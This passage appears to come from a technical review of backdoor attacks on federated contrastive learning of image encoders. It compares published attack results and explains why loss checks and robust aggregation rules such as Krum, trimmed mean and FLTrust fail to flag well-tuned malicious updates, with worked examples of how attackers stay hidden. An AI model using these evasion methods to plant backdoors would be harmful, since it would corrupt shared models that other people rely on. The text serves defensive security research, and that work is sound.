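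Part of this jump may come from the random selection. A tenth of 25 clients is two or three, and the chance that the server draws none of them in a given round is 35% for two and 20% for three. With five malicious clients, it is only about 6%. The smaller groups therefore had less weight in an average round and were absent from more rounds. The split trigger used by Qian and colleagues also had four pieces, and two or three clients with one piece each can't cover all four. This may partly explain why it failed at 10%.

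The 30-round limit also affects the results, since the attack success rate was still rising in some runs. It rose faster with more malicious clients, as in the toy model. On CIFAR-100 it fluctuated considerably even after becoming high, so any single figure from that dataset is less reliable.

Qian and colleagues also started some attacks early, in round 5 for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and in round 35 for CIFAR-100. These attacks succeeded too, but their success rates rose much more slowly than those of attacks on a nearly finished encoder. This fits the explanation for model replacement, because benign updates are larger early in training and overwrite more of what the attacker adds.

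The backdoor survives FedAvg even without the disagreement that non-IID data cause among benign clients. When Qian and colleagues gave every client a random sample of all classes, an attack with 20% malicious clients still reached a success rate of 91.42% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 83.56%, higher than with non-IID data. Huang and colleagues found slightly higher success rates with IID data in all their comparisons. Non-IID data do cause other problems when the server has to tell clients apart.

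The type of network mattered more. With 20% malicious clients, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85.14% for ResNet-34 and 88.93% for ResNet-50, both larger versions of the ResNet-18 used in the main experiments. It was 43.99% for VGG19, an older design without the shortcut connections that ResNets have between layers. Qian and colleagues suspect that these connections make it easier to link the trigger to the target class. However, the VGG19 encoder also had a lower clean accuracy, 47% compared with around 70% for the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the connections.

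Huang and colleagues gave the attacker better conditions. In every round, their server included the three malicious clients and seven benign clients drawn at random. The malicious clients made ten passes over their images per round, while the benign clients made one. The attack also started from an encoder that benign clients had already trained for 200 rounds. With IID data and three shared targets, the attack success rates were 78.49% on house numbers, 93.28% on CIFAR-10 and 95.54% on traffic signs, compared with baselines of 30.87%, 11.58% and 18.01% without an attack.

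When each malicious client pursued a separate target, only one client in ten trained for any given backdoor, yet the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 96.05% with IID data and 91.23% with non-IID data. Qian and colleagues' shared trigger reached 56.49% when a tenth of the clients were malicious. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, including the network and the training data. But the malicious clients in the first experiment participated constantly and made ten times as many training passes, and either would strengthen their influence on the average without changing their number. The share of malicious clients therefore isn't enough to estimate a server's risk.

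### What happens when the attacker is absent

In the toy model, a backdoor fades slowly once the malicious clients stop. But Huang and colleagues write that the global model will quickly forget the backdoor unless the server keeps selecting the malicious clients for multiple rounds.

Wang and colleagues measured the decline by running Qian and colleagues' ordinary three-term attack with five clients, one of them malicious, then removing the malicious client and continuing training. The attack success rate fell from 95.75% when the attack stopped to 58.72% after 100 further rounds of benign training. Wang and colleagues present this drop as a weakness of the older attack, since they were promoting a more persistent one of their own. But it's bad news for a defender that more than half of the triggered images were still misclassified.

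If the decline were exponential, the success rate would take about 140 rounds to halve, roughly four times as long as $u$ does in the toy model. To match these two measurements, the benign pull would have to be about 0.005 instead of 0.02. This estimate is rough because the success rate is not the same quantity as the strength $u$, and two points don't determine the shape of a curve. The clients in this experiment also trained with a small learning rate (0.001), so benign training may have changed the encoder unusually slowly. Larger benign updates would probably erase the backdoor sooner. Qian and colleagues found that their backdoor lasted longer when malicious clients kept part of the network fixed during training.

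An attacker might also return from time to time. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their two-stage attack, BADFSS, by varying how often the one malicious client among five attacked. They tested each frequency with and without scaling the malicious update.

| The client attacks | Success rate, unscaled | Success rate, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| every round | 96.05% | 96.48% |
| every 2nd round | 96.58% | 96.12% |
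| every 4th round | 87.27% | 92.91% |
| every 8th round | 84.57% | 87.95% |
| every 16th round | 72.84% | 85.35% |

Scaling made no real difference when the client attacked in every round or every other round, but it added more than twelve points when the client attacked in one round out of sixteen. A frequent attacker can let the backdoor accumulate, so it doesn't need oversized updates that a server could easily notice.

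The unscaled result at the longest interval is surprisingly high. The malicious client attacked about six times in 100 rounds, with a weight of one fifth each time, so its malicious updates made up only 1.25% of everything the server averaged. With the original constants, the toy model predicts a backdoor strength of about 0.2 to 0.3. Either real forgetting is slower than in the toy model, or a fairly weak backdoor is enough to mislead the classifier on most images. Wang and colleagues' measurement suggests that slow forgetting is at least part of the reason.

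The 72.84% may overstate how well BADFSS works in general. As in Zhang and colleagues' other tests, the choice of labels and datasets favours it. If the attacks were evenly spaced from the start, the last one also came only a few rounds before training ended, leaving little time for the backdoor to fade. An attacker who appears occasionally but is absent for the final hundred rounds would probably do worse.

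### Attackers in larger systems

All these systems are small, and their malicious clients take part more often than they would in a system with thousands of phones. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of clients to 80, with eight per round and one malicious client, and BADFSS still reached 92.24% on CIFAR-10 with IID data. However, their server selected the malicious client in every round, so a client that made up 1.25% of the population had an eighth of the weight in every average. With random selection, it would have taken part in only about one round in ten.

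*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) criticises this habit in research on supervised federated learning. It notes that leading attack papers assume the attacker controls up to 25% of all clients, and defence papers up to 50%. For systems made up of many phones or similar devices, it considers at most 1% realistic and tests populations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients. To control more, an attacker would have to buy devices at about $25 each and take control of their software, rent a large botnet, or compromise a popular app. The paper's experiments concern attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, so they don't show how well a backdoor would work, but the argument about cost applies to both.

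Suppose 1% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws 50 clients at random per round. About 61% of rounds would then have no malicious client, and in the others each malicious client would have a weight of 2%. In the toy model, the backdoor settles at an average strength of about 0.2 with the original constants. With the slower forgetting that fits Wang and colleagues' measurement, it settles at about 0.5, but takes around 70 rounds to close half the gap to that level. Dilution should therefore help a great deal in a large system, but how much depends on how fast the encoder forgets the backdoor, which nobody has measured at that scale for contrastive encoders. The lowest malicious share that Qian and colleagues tried was 10%, but success rates fell steeply between 20% and 10%, which gives some reason to expect a weak attack at 1%.

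This protection also requires a limit on the size of updates. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, only eight of the 80,000 participants (0.01%) were attackers, but they succeeded because they scaled up their updates to cancel the dilution from averaging.

An attacker may not have to compromise real devices if anyone can join. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares compromised clients with fake ones that an attacker creates and registers, in a system with 3,400 clients. It puts the cost of a 5% malicious share at $17,000 with compromised clients and $179 with fake ones. The compromised clients lowered the model's accuracy by 3.03 percentage points, and the fake ones by 1.44. But an attacker can make up for the weaker effect by registering more fake clients, since a 20% share cost $850 and lowered accuracy by 7.54 points.

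These figures also concern overall accuracy in supervised learning, and it's unclear how well they carry over to backdoors. But fake clients might suit an attack on a contrastive encoder well, because they need no labels, and Huang and colleagues found that a large public image collection can stand in for the benign clients' data. Where registration is open and cheap, a malicious share of 10% or 20% is therefore more plausible than the price of real phones would suggest.

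In a system with few participants, each one has a substantial weight. If ten hospitals train an encoder together, all of them will probably take part in every round. The hospitals know one another, so an outsider can't simply register fake members. But an attacker who takes over the training software at one hospital has a tenth of the weight in every round until someone notices. Averaging can do little to dilute a backdoor with that much weight, and nothing in the other nine hospitals' data trains the encoder to remove it.

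## Why the global loss does not reveal the backdoor

Kuniyilh and Machacy write that malicious updates are "indistinguishable from benign updates in terms of global loss contributions". If so, a server that can't dilute a malicious update also can't detect it by checking whether the training loss gets worse, as it should when an update harms the encoder. They attribute this claim to Huang and colleagues' experiments, which measured attack success, clean accuracy and the similarity of embeddings, but not the loss. The claim therefore rests on an argument about how the loss works, plus any indirect evidence from the accuracy figures.

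### Who measures the loss

Huang and colleagues define the goal of federated contrastive learning as minimising the mean of the clients' losses. With $C$ clients, this is

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} F_i(\theta)$$

where $F_i(\theta)$ is the average contrastive loss of the encoder $\theta$ on client $i$'s images. FedAvg never computes $F$. The server only averages updates, and it has none of the clients' images, so it couldn't compute $F$ even if it wanted to.

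The server could ask clients to report their losses, but a malicious client can report any number. Zhang and colleagues point out that current federated systems have no way to verify whether a client trained correctly, and a self-reported loss is no easier to verify. The client may not even need to lie, because it can truthfully report the ordinary contrastive loss on its clean images.

The server could ask other clients to evaluate each upload, and this check would be harder to cheat because most clients are honest. But they would have to download one another's encoders, which requires a lot of communication and reduces privacy somewhat, and their images don't contain the trigger either. We therefore assume the best case for the server, in which it has a good collection of public images and measures the loss of every uploaded encoder itself.

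### Clean and triggered images

Let $p$ be the share of the server's images that contain the trigger. An update changes the average loss on clean images by $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ and the average loss on triggered images by $\Delta_{\text{trig}}$. If every image had its own separate loss, the total change would be

$$\Delta F = (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + p\,\Delta_{\text{trig}}$$

Only the attacker adds the trigger to images, so $p$ is practically zero for the server. Even if one image in 10,000 contained a similar pattern and the update raised the loss on such images by 2, the average loss would rise by only 0.0002.

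The remaining change is on clean images, and the attacker's clean-image term keeps it small. If an update changes the cosine similarity between any two views by at most $\epsilon$, the logarithms of the numerator and denominator in the contrastive loss each change by at most $\epsilon/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The loss therefore changes by at most $2\epsilon/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss changes by at most 0.04.

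The attacker's term doesn't guarantee a small $\epsilon$. It constrains the embeddings of whole images, whereas the contrastive loss uses random crops and compares the projector's outputs. An encoder could match the global one on whole images and still differ somewhat on crops. But both encoders start the round with the same parameters, so large differences on crops alone seem unlikely.

There is one more complication. Images in a batch serve as each other's negatives, so a contrastive loss isn't a simple average of separate losses. Each triggered image adds two terms to the denominator of every clean view's loss. The change on clean images therefore depends on how many triggered images are present, and the same goes for the change on triggered images:

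$$\Delta F(p) = (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}(p) + p\,\Delta_{\text{trig}}(p)$$

If the backdoor moves triggered images closer to trucks, the loss on a clean photograph of a truck rises because some of its negatives are now too similar to it. But triggered views make up only a share of about $p$ of the terms in the denominator of that loss, so for small $p$ the rise is roughly proportional to $p$. As $p$ goes to zero, both this rise and the triggered part of the loss disappear, and the server again measures only the change on clean images.

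### A worked example

Take a batch of 256 images and a temperature of 0.5. Suppose the encoder is very good, so that two views of the same image have a similarity of 1 and views of different images have a similarity of 0. Each view has one partner and 510 negatives, and its loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{1/0.5}}{e^{1/0.5}+510\,e^{0}} = -\ln\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+510} \approx 4.25$$

If a malicious update slightly damages the encoder and lowers the similarity between partners to 0.98, the loss is 4.29, and the server would have to detect a difference of 0.04.

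Suppose every image in the batch contains the trigger, and the backdoored encoder gives them all the same embedding. The loss is then $\ln 511$, or about 6.24, the same as for a useless encoder, because the backdoored encoder can't tell triggered images apart.

Real backdoors come close to this. Huang and colleagues compared triggered test images with the reference image and found that most similarities were close to 1. Even a much weaker backdoor would show up clearly. If different triggered images had a similarity of only 0.5 to each other, the loss would still be 5.24, one unit higher than for clean images.

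So the loss can reveal the backdoor, but only on images with the trigger, which the server doesn't have. If the server knew the trigger, it could add it to any 256 images and run this test in seconds. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, the malicious clients put the trigger on every image they held, so the loss over all clients' training images would look suspicious if every client calculated it honestly. But the malicious clients would calculate the loss on their own images, and they could report a false value.

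The signal also fades quickly when triggered images are mixed with clean ones. The following figures extend the example, assuming that the trigger is visible in both views of an image and that the shared embedding has a similarity of 0 to the clean images in the batch:

| Triggered images in a batch of 256 | Average loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | – |
| 3 (about 1%) | 4.25 | 0.0006 |
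| 26 (about 10%) | 4.30 | 0.05 |
| 128 (50%) | 4.96 | 0.71 |
| 256 (100%) | 6.24 | 1.99 |

A single triggered image wouldn't raise the loss, because its two views match each other and differ from everything else in the batch, just like the views of an ordinary truck. The loss rises only when a batch contains several triggered images that the encoder can't separate. At 10%, the increase is about as large as the one from the slight encoder damage in the first calculation.

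Random cropping makes triggered images somewhat easier to notice. If a crop cuts the trigger out of one view, the two views get unrelated embeddings, and their loss is 6.24 even in an otherwise clean batch. But if the two crops are independent, at most half of all crop pairs show the trigger in exactly one view, so cropping adds at most about $p$ to the average loss, where $p$ is the fraction of images that are triggered. When 1% of the images are triggered, the increase is at most about 0.01.

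Data-level attacks might be hard to detect even from the loss on triggered images, since that loss fell at about the same pace as the loss on clean images in Li and colleagues' contrastive models. The jump in loss to 6.24 comes from a different kind of attack, in which the attacker trains the encoder directly to give all triggered images the same embedding.

### Ordinary variation

The loss also varies for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. With a batch of 128 images instead of 256, the perfect encoder in the example would have a loss of 3.57 instead of 4.25. This change of 0.68 is about 17 times the difference the server has to detect, even though the encoder is the same. Random crops and colour changes also make the measured loss vary from one pass to the next.

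The server can remove both of these problems by testing all uploaded encoders on the same batches with the same crops and colours. A difference of 0.04 would then be easy to measure, but the server wouldn't know whether such a difference is normal among honest clients, who have different images.

The papers on federated attacks report accuracies and not the spread of losses among honest clients, so accuracy has to serve as a rough substitute. Zhang and colleagues trained encoders with different amounts of variation between clients, which they controlled with a parameter $\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ means that the clients' data differ more. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

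| $\alpha$ | No attack | BADFSS attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.01% | 80.45% | −0.56 |
| 0.1 | 73.85% | 73.04% | −0.81 |
| 0.05 | 64.09% | 62.78% | −1.31 |

Uneven data lowered accuracy by up to 17 points, while the attack lowered it by about one point. On Tiny-ImageNet with the most uneven data, accuracy was a point higher with the attack than without it.

Other choices in the set-up also matter a lot. *ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which malicious clients coordinate and each train with a piece of the trigger. Without any attack, its encoder trained on CIFAR-100 reached 71.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *HPE*, by several of the same researchers, reported 80.41% for the same pair of datasets, using a different contrastive method, fewer clients and more rounds.

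These figures imply that a server can't judge an encoder by its accuracy or loss alone. It needs a clean reference from the same system, which it normally can't get because it doesn't know which clients are honest. The figures compare whole training runs, so they don't measure how much honest uploads differ within one round.

Uneven data could also make an honest client look worse than a malicious one. An honest client that has only images of cats and ships may improve the encoder on those two classes and make it slightly worse on the other eight, while a malicious client's clean-image term keeps its encoder close to the global one. A server that rejected every upload with a higher loss than the current encoder might therefore reject honest clients before malicious ones.

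Malicious updates should differ from benign ones in one respect. Benign training lowers the contrastive loss, at least on the client's own images, while the clean-image term discourages any change to clean embeddings, including improvements. A malicious client might therefore stand out early in training, when honest clients make rapid progress and it makes none. Nobody seems to have tested this for contrastive encoders. It would also help little late in training, when honest clients make almost no progress either. Most of the attacks in Qian and colleagues' experiments began at that stage.

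### How much clean accuracy attacks cost

The accuracy of downstream classifiers is an indirect test of the claim about the loss, because an update that badly damaged the embeddings of clean images would probably lower the accuracy and raise the loss.

Qian and colleagues' results support the claim best. With 20% malicious clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.52% before the attack to 70.35% after it. This drop slightly understates the attack's effect on accuracy, because the encoder would have kept improving without the attack. A run with no malicious clients reached 71.06%, so the attack probably lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points.

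Accuracy also fell as the share of malicious clients grew, from 70.40% at a 10% share to 70.23% at 30% and 69.91% at 40%. The steady decline suggests that the damage is real, but it would be hard to notice. The standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about half a point on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Someone comparing two encoders on separate sets of images would need about 34,000 labelled images in each set for a gap of 0.7 points to equal two standard errors. Testing both encoders on the same images would take fewer, but a server in a system built for unlabelled data may have hardly any labelled images.

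The server wouldn't see accuracy drop during the attack either. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose along with the attack success rate, even when the attack began near the start of training. This surprised them because earlier work on supervised systems had suggested that early attacks harm the model's main task.

The drop in accuracy was a little larger in some of the other tests. With IID data and 20% malicious clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.65%, compared with 79.78% when a defence kept the malicious clients out. With 30% malicious clients, it was 77.96% compared with 79.61%, still a difference of less than two points.

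Other researchers have measured much larger drops, sometimes with nearly the same attack:

| Attack | Tested by | Training data → task | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-term, shared trigger | Qian and colleagues | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 71.06% | 70.35% |
| Three-term, separate targets | Huang and colleagues | STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 77.07% | 76.94% |
| Three-term, separate targets | Huang and colleagues | STL-10 → house numbers | 61.28% | 56.88% |
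| BadEncoder | Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 81.01% | 70.52% |
| BadEncoder | Wang and colleagues, *HPE* | CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.23% | 75.29% |
| BadEncoder | Wang and colleagues, *ADCA* | CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 76.91% | 74.29% |
| Qian and colleagues' attack | Wang and colleagues, *HPE* | CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.23% | 67.36% |

The drop on house numbers is unlikely to be chance, because Huang and colleagues averaged ten runs and accuracy fell by a similar amount whether or not the malicious clients shared their targets. One reason may be that these clients applied the clean-image term only to their own photographs of animals and vehicles, so the term didn't directly stop the embeddings of digits from changing. This can't be the whole explanation, because traffic signs don't look much like those photographs either, and accuracy on them fell by less than half a point in the same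 IID experiments.

Testing the encoder only on CIFAR-10 photographs would have missed the problem, because accuracy on them hardly changed. To detect it, the server's operator would have had to test on house numbers too, without knowing that someone would later use the encoder for them.

The clearest counterexample to the claim that the backdoor stays hidden is BadEncoder, which lowered accuracy by more than ten points on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and from 90.67% to 80.47% on traffic signs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this, too, to the mismatch with the global encoder. When they added attention alignment to BadEncoder, accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 78.54%. When they removed it from their own attack, accuracy fell from 80.45% to 73.96% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.92% to 74.01% on traffic signs. A mismatch therefore seems both to weaken the backdoor and to make the damage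 visible.

Some of their other figures are harder to believe. The three data-level attacks altered only 1% of the images and did not modify the training loss, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5 to 8.5 points. Under one of them, BASSL, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 15 points when the classifier was trained on 10% of the labels, but by only 3 points when it was trained on 1%. The encoder should be equally damaged in both cases. Perhaps the classifiers or the attacks were poorly tuned in some of these runs.

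Tuning probably explains much of the disagreement between papers as well. BadEncoder lowered accuracy by 10.5 points in one paper and by about 2 to 2.6 in two others, although the datasets and set-ups also differed. Qian and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by almost ten points when Wang and colleagues ran it for *HPE*. In the original experiments, which used the same two datasets, accuracy rose from 66.95% to 68.46%.

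Researchers also tend to find that their own attack does the least damage. In the tests for *ADCA*, the new attack lowered performance by 0.1 to 1.7 points, while five older ones lowered it by 1.0 to 10.3. In their inventors' main comparisons, the new attack in *HPE* lowered performance by at most 1.2 points and BADFSS by at most 1.8. This pattern is a reason to distrust the rankings, but a defender should still take the low figures seriously. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will presumably tune an attack as carefully as its inventors did, and more carefully than rival researchers did.

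### What a check on clean data would catch

A server with some labelled images, or a trusted encoder for comparison, could still catch attacks that lower the encoder's accuracy. Attacks designed for labelled training lowered accuracy by about 20 points or more in Zhang and colleagues' system. An attack without the clean-image term would probably do similar damage, judging by Jia and colleagues' experiment on a single encoder. Averaging would dilute the harm from one upload, so testing each upload separately would work better than waiting for the global encoder to get worse.

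Malicious updates look benign when the server tests them on clean images, provided that the attacker's clean images resemble the server's, the malicious encoder stays compatible with the global one, and the attack begins late in training. An attacker can meet most of these conditions without knowing anything about the other clients. It can also measure the loss and accuracy on its own clean images before uploading an update, and keep training if the results look suspicious.

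When the server has only clean images, a well-tuned malicious update is nearly indistinguishable from an honest one, though this isn't true of malicious updates in general. With more clean images, the server could measure small differences more precisely, but it still couldn't determine whether an attacker or an honest client with unusual data had caused them.

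## Why outlier-based aggregation rules miss the update

A server that can't judge an upload by its loss can still compare uploads with one another, as robust aggregation rules do. These rules replace FedAvg's mean with a calculation meant to limit the influence of a minority of malicious clients. Most look for outliers, on the assumption that honest updates resemble one another and malicious ones don't. That assumption can fail in federated contrastive learning, where honest updates differ a lot and malicious ones can end up in the middle of them.

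### Clipping and noise

The simplest rule limits the length of each update. The server chooses a bound $M$, shortens any longer update to length $M$ without changing its direction, and usually adds some random noise $\xi^t$:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{i\in S_t}\frac{\delta_i^t}{\max(1,\ \|\delta_i^t\|/M)} + \xi^t$$

This assumes that a backdoor needs an unusually long update. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested the rule on a classifier of handwritten digits with 30 clients per round, including one attacker who wanted certain people's sevens labeled as ones. Because the attacker sent only one of the 30 updates, it had to scale its update up. In most rounds, 90% of the benign updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on accuracy. The attack got through a bound of 5, but adding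 noise as well as applying that bound helped.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports similar results for supervised training on CIFAR-10. There, clipping alone lowered the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26%, and clipping with noise lowered it to 16%.

On contrastive encoders, clipping with noise worked against Huang and colleagues' scaled attack but failed against malicious clients that sent unscaled updates in every round. The attack success rate then stayed high whether or not those clients shared their targets. (The review by Kuniyilh and Machacy lists *BAGEL* as having considered no defence, which is a mistake.)

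If three of ten clients are malicious, they don't need long updates to plant a backdoor. A limit on update length that is loose enough not to change benign updates won't change malicious updates of the same length either. If the server lowers the limit until it shortens every update, all ten updates end up the same length, and each malicious client still has a tenth of the weight in the average.

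A rough calculation shows a different problem with adding noise. Suppose the backdoor corresponds to one direction in parameter space, and the malicious clients move the encoder a distance $\ell$ along it in every round. After $T$ rounds they have moved it by $T\ell$, while independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per parameter has moved it by only about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ along the same direction. To match the malicious clients, the noise needs $\sigma = \ell\sqrt{T}$. But the server adds noise to all $d$ parameters, so the total length of the noise in each round is $\ell\sqrt{Td}$. For 30 rounds and ten million parameters, that is more than 17,000 times the length of the malicious push, which would ruin the encoder. Real networks aren't linear, and the supervised results show that much weaker noise can help somewhat, but it can't cancel a push that repeats in the same direction.

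Sun and colleagues' system also had a protection that contrastive learning lacks. Their benign clients could hold correctly labelled sevens from the affected writers, so ordinary training worked directly against the backdoor. In Huang and colleagues' system, no benign client had an image with the trigger. Sun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who can return in many rounds might find a better strategy under a length bound.

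### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues followed their proof that fixed weights can't resist a single Byzantine machine with a rule of their own, Krum. It uses only one of the uploaded updates and ignores the rest. If the server expects at most $f$ malicious clients among $n$, it gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j\,\in\,N(i)} \|\delta_i-\delta_j\|^2$$

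Here $N(i)$ is the set of those neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the global update. The score ignores distant updates because two colluding attackers could otherwise send one extreme update to shift the average and a second that equals the shifted average.

Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$ and assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient $g$. Let $\rho$ be the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an honest update and $g$. The proof requires $c\,\rho < \|g\|$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on $n$ and $f$. With ten clients and $f=3$, $c$ is about 9.1, so $\rho$ must be less than about 11% of the true gradient's length. When training has nearly converged, the gradient is close to zero but the clients still differ, so the condition fails. Most of Qian and colleagues' attacks start at that stage.

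Suppose an encoder has one parameter. Five benign clients send the updates −5, −2, 2, 4 and 6, and two malicious clients send 0 and 0.2. The server is correctly configured for two attackers, so it scores each update by how close it is to its three nearest neighbours.

| Update | Client | Nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | benign | −2, 0, 0.2 | 61.04 |
| −2 | benign | 0, 0.2, −5 | 17.84 |
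| 0 | malicious | 0.2, −2, 2 | **8.04** |
| 0.2 | malicious | 0, 2, −2 | 8.12 |
| 2 | benign | 0.2, 0, 4 | 11.24 |
| 4 | benign | 2, 6, 0.2 | 22.44 |
| 6 | benign | 4, 2, 0.2 | 53.64 |

Krum picks the malicious update at 0 and ranks the other malicious update second. The benign updates have a mean of 1 and typically lie 4 away from it. With seven clients and $f=2$, Krum's guarantee requires that distance to be below about 0.14.

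An update of 0 to the first parameter can still carry a backdoor, because a real encoder has millions of other parameters. Suppose the example has a second parameter that benign clients leave at 0 and both malicious clients raise by 3, which is three times the benign clients' average progress on the first parameter. The malicious update's score rises to 26.04, and the best benign score rises to 29.24. Krum still picks the malicious update because its score is lower, and adds the whole backdoor step to the global encoder.

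Krum would have worked if the benign clients had agreed more closely. Suppose the benign updates were 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1, which have the same mean of 1, and the malicious updates were still 0 and 0.2. The benign scores would then be at most 0.035, and the malicious scores would be 1.09 and 1.75.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, found this problem in supervised learning. They tested Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that removes the $f$ updates with the highest scores and averages the rest, and gave it the exact number of attackers. It did especially badly on non-IID data. Multi-Krum removed honest clients' updates when these varied more than the attackers' updates.

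### How malicious updates become central

Benign clients in a contrastive system return different encoders even when their data are IID, because each client has a limited number of images and randomly crops and recolours them. This would happen even if two clients had the same images. Non-IID data increase these differences.

The malicious clients have more in common than the benign clients do. They share a reference image, and the clean-image term keeps their encoders near the global encoder, so their updates can be close to one another and fairly close to the centre of all the updates.

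High-dimensional geometry also makes malicious updates harder to detect as outliers. Each benign update can be written as a common mean plus an individual deviation of length $\rho$. Independent deviations in millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two benign updates is about $2\rho^2$. If a malicious update lies at distance $D$ from the mean, its squared distance to a benign update is about $D^2+\rho^2$. So whenever $D<\rho$, the malicious update is closer to each benign update than the benign updates are to one another.

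Krum can select a malicious update even when it lies slightly further from the mean than the benign ones. Suppose there are ten clients, two of which are malicious and send nearly identical updates. With $f=3$, each score has five terms. A malicious client's score is about $4(D^2+\rho^2)$, because the distance to the other malicious update adds almost nothing. When $D$ is at least $\rho$, a benign client's score is about $10\rho^2$. The malicious score is lower until $D^2$ reaches $1.5\rho^2$, so a malicious update can be up to 22% further from the mean and still be selected.

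The evidence that real encoders behave like this is partly indirect. Qian and colleagues infer from the failure of parameter-based rules that malicious parameters deviate very little from benign ones, but they don't report the distances. They tested embeddings more directly, by passing one image through 40 benign encoders, 10 malicious ones and the global encoder, then plotting the embeddings in two dimensions. With both IID and non-IID data, the malicious embeddings formed a tight group near the global encoder's, inside the region covered by the benign ones. Such plots distort distances, so they are good evidence of grouping but weaker evidence of how central the group is.

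The optimiser may also have contributed. Benign clients in these experiments trained with Adam, which takes steps of roughly constant size even when gradients are small, while malicious clients trained with ordinary gradient descent. This difference could have made benign updates longer for reasons unrelated to their data.

The spread of benign updates relative to malicious ones matters more to the failure of rules like Krum than the absence of labels does. Kuniyilh and Machacy attribute the weakness of federated defences to contrastive learning's reliance on similarity between representations instead of labels, but this can't be the main reason these rules fail, since they never used labels.

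### Trimmed mean

Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it as follows. For parameter $k$, the server sorts the values from all $m$ clients, removes the largest and smallest share $\beta$, and averages the remaining set $U_k$:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{x\in U_k} x$$

The share $\beta$ should be at least the malicious share $\alpha$. A malicious value can then survive only if it lies within the range of honest values, so the rule protects well when that range is narrow.

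Yin and colleagues assume that every machine draws its $n$ data points from the same distribution. For well-behaved (strongly convex) losses, the error is then of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The attacker's part, $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, shrinks as machines get more data, because their honest gradients become more alike. Non-IID clients don't become alike in this way. A client with more and more pictures of cats and ships still doesn't learn about frogs.

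A large number of parameters can also make trimmed mean less accurate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares trimmed mean with the best achievable rule when honest gradients are known only to have bounded covariance. In the worst case, trimmed mean's error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For ten million parameters, this factor is more than 3,000.

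In the Krum example, trimming two values from each end leaves 0, 0.2 and 2. Two of these three values come from the malicious clients, so their share of the average rises from two sevenths in the plain mean to two thirds. Trimmed mean would do better on the second parameter, where both malicious clients propose 3 and everyone else proposes 0, because it would remove both 3s.

Trimming therefore easily removes a backdoor confined to a few parameters that benign clients barely change. But if the backdoor is spread evenly over many parameters, each malicious value differs from the benign mean by only $D/\rho$ standard deviations, which is half a standard deviation for $D=0.5\rho$. With ten clients and two values trimmed from each end, the cutoff is roughly 0.8 standard deviations from the mean, so most of the malicious values are kept.

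### FLTrust

Outlier rules have no independent way of knowing which group of clients is honest. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, therefore give the server a small clean dataset, called the root dataset. The server trains on it like a client and gets its own update $\delta_0$. It gives client $i$ a trust score based on the direction of the client's update,

$$T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\delta_i,\delta_0)\big)$$

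then rescales all updates to the length of $\delta_0$ and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{\eta}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|\delta_0\|}{\|\delta_i\|}\,\delta_i$$

This worked very well in supervised learning. A digit classifier trained with 60% malicious clients had an error rate of 4%, the same as with FedAvg and no attack. The method requires a root dataset whose distribution doesn't differ too much from that of the clients' combined data.

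In a contrastive system, $\delta_0$ may be a poor guide to which clients are benign. The server computes it from a small set of images with random augmentations, and a benign client whose data covers two classes can be expected to move in a different direction from a server whose data covers ten. A malicious client that preserves the encoder's ordinary performance needn't move against the server's direction either. The rule divides by the sum of the scores, so only the ratios between scores affect the weights. If each benign client scored 0.05 and each malicious one 0.04, two malicious clients out of ten would still have a sixth of the total weight.

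FLTrust's rescaling can help the attacker. Cao and colleagues included it to shrink oversized updates, but it also enlarges short ones. Suppose the server's and the benign clients' updates have length 1, the malicious updates have length 0.5, and all trust scores are equal. FLTrust then doubles the malicious contribution compared with plain averaging. It is unknown whether malicious updates are usually this short.

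### FLAME, RFLBAT and FLARE

FLAME is one of three newer rules that Qian and colleagues used as strong baselines in their comparison. They describe it as improving on clipping with noise by adjusting the length bound during training and limiting the noise to preserve accuracy. A better bound still doesn't help against malicious updates of ordinary length.

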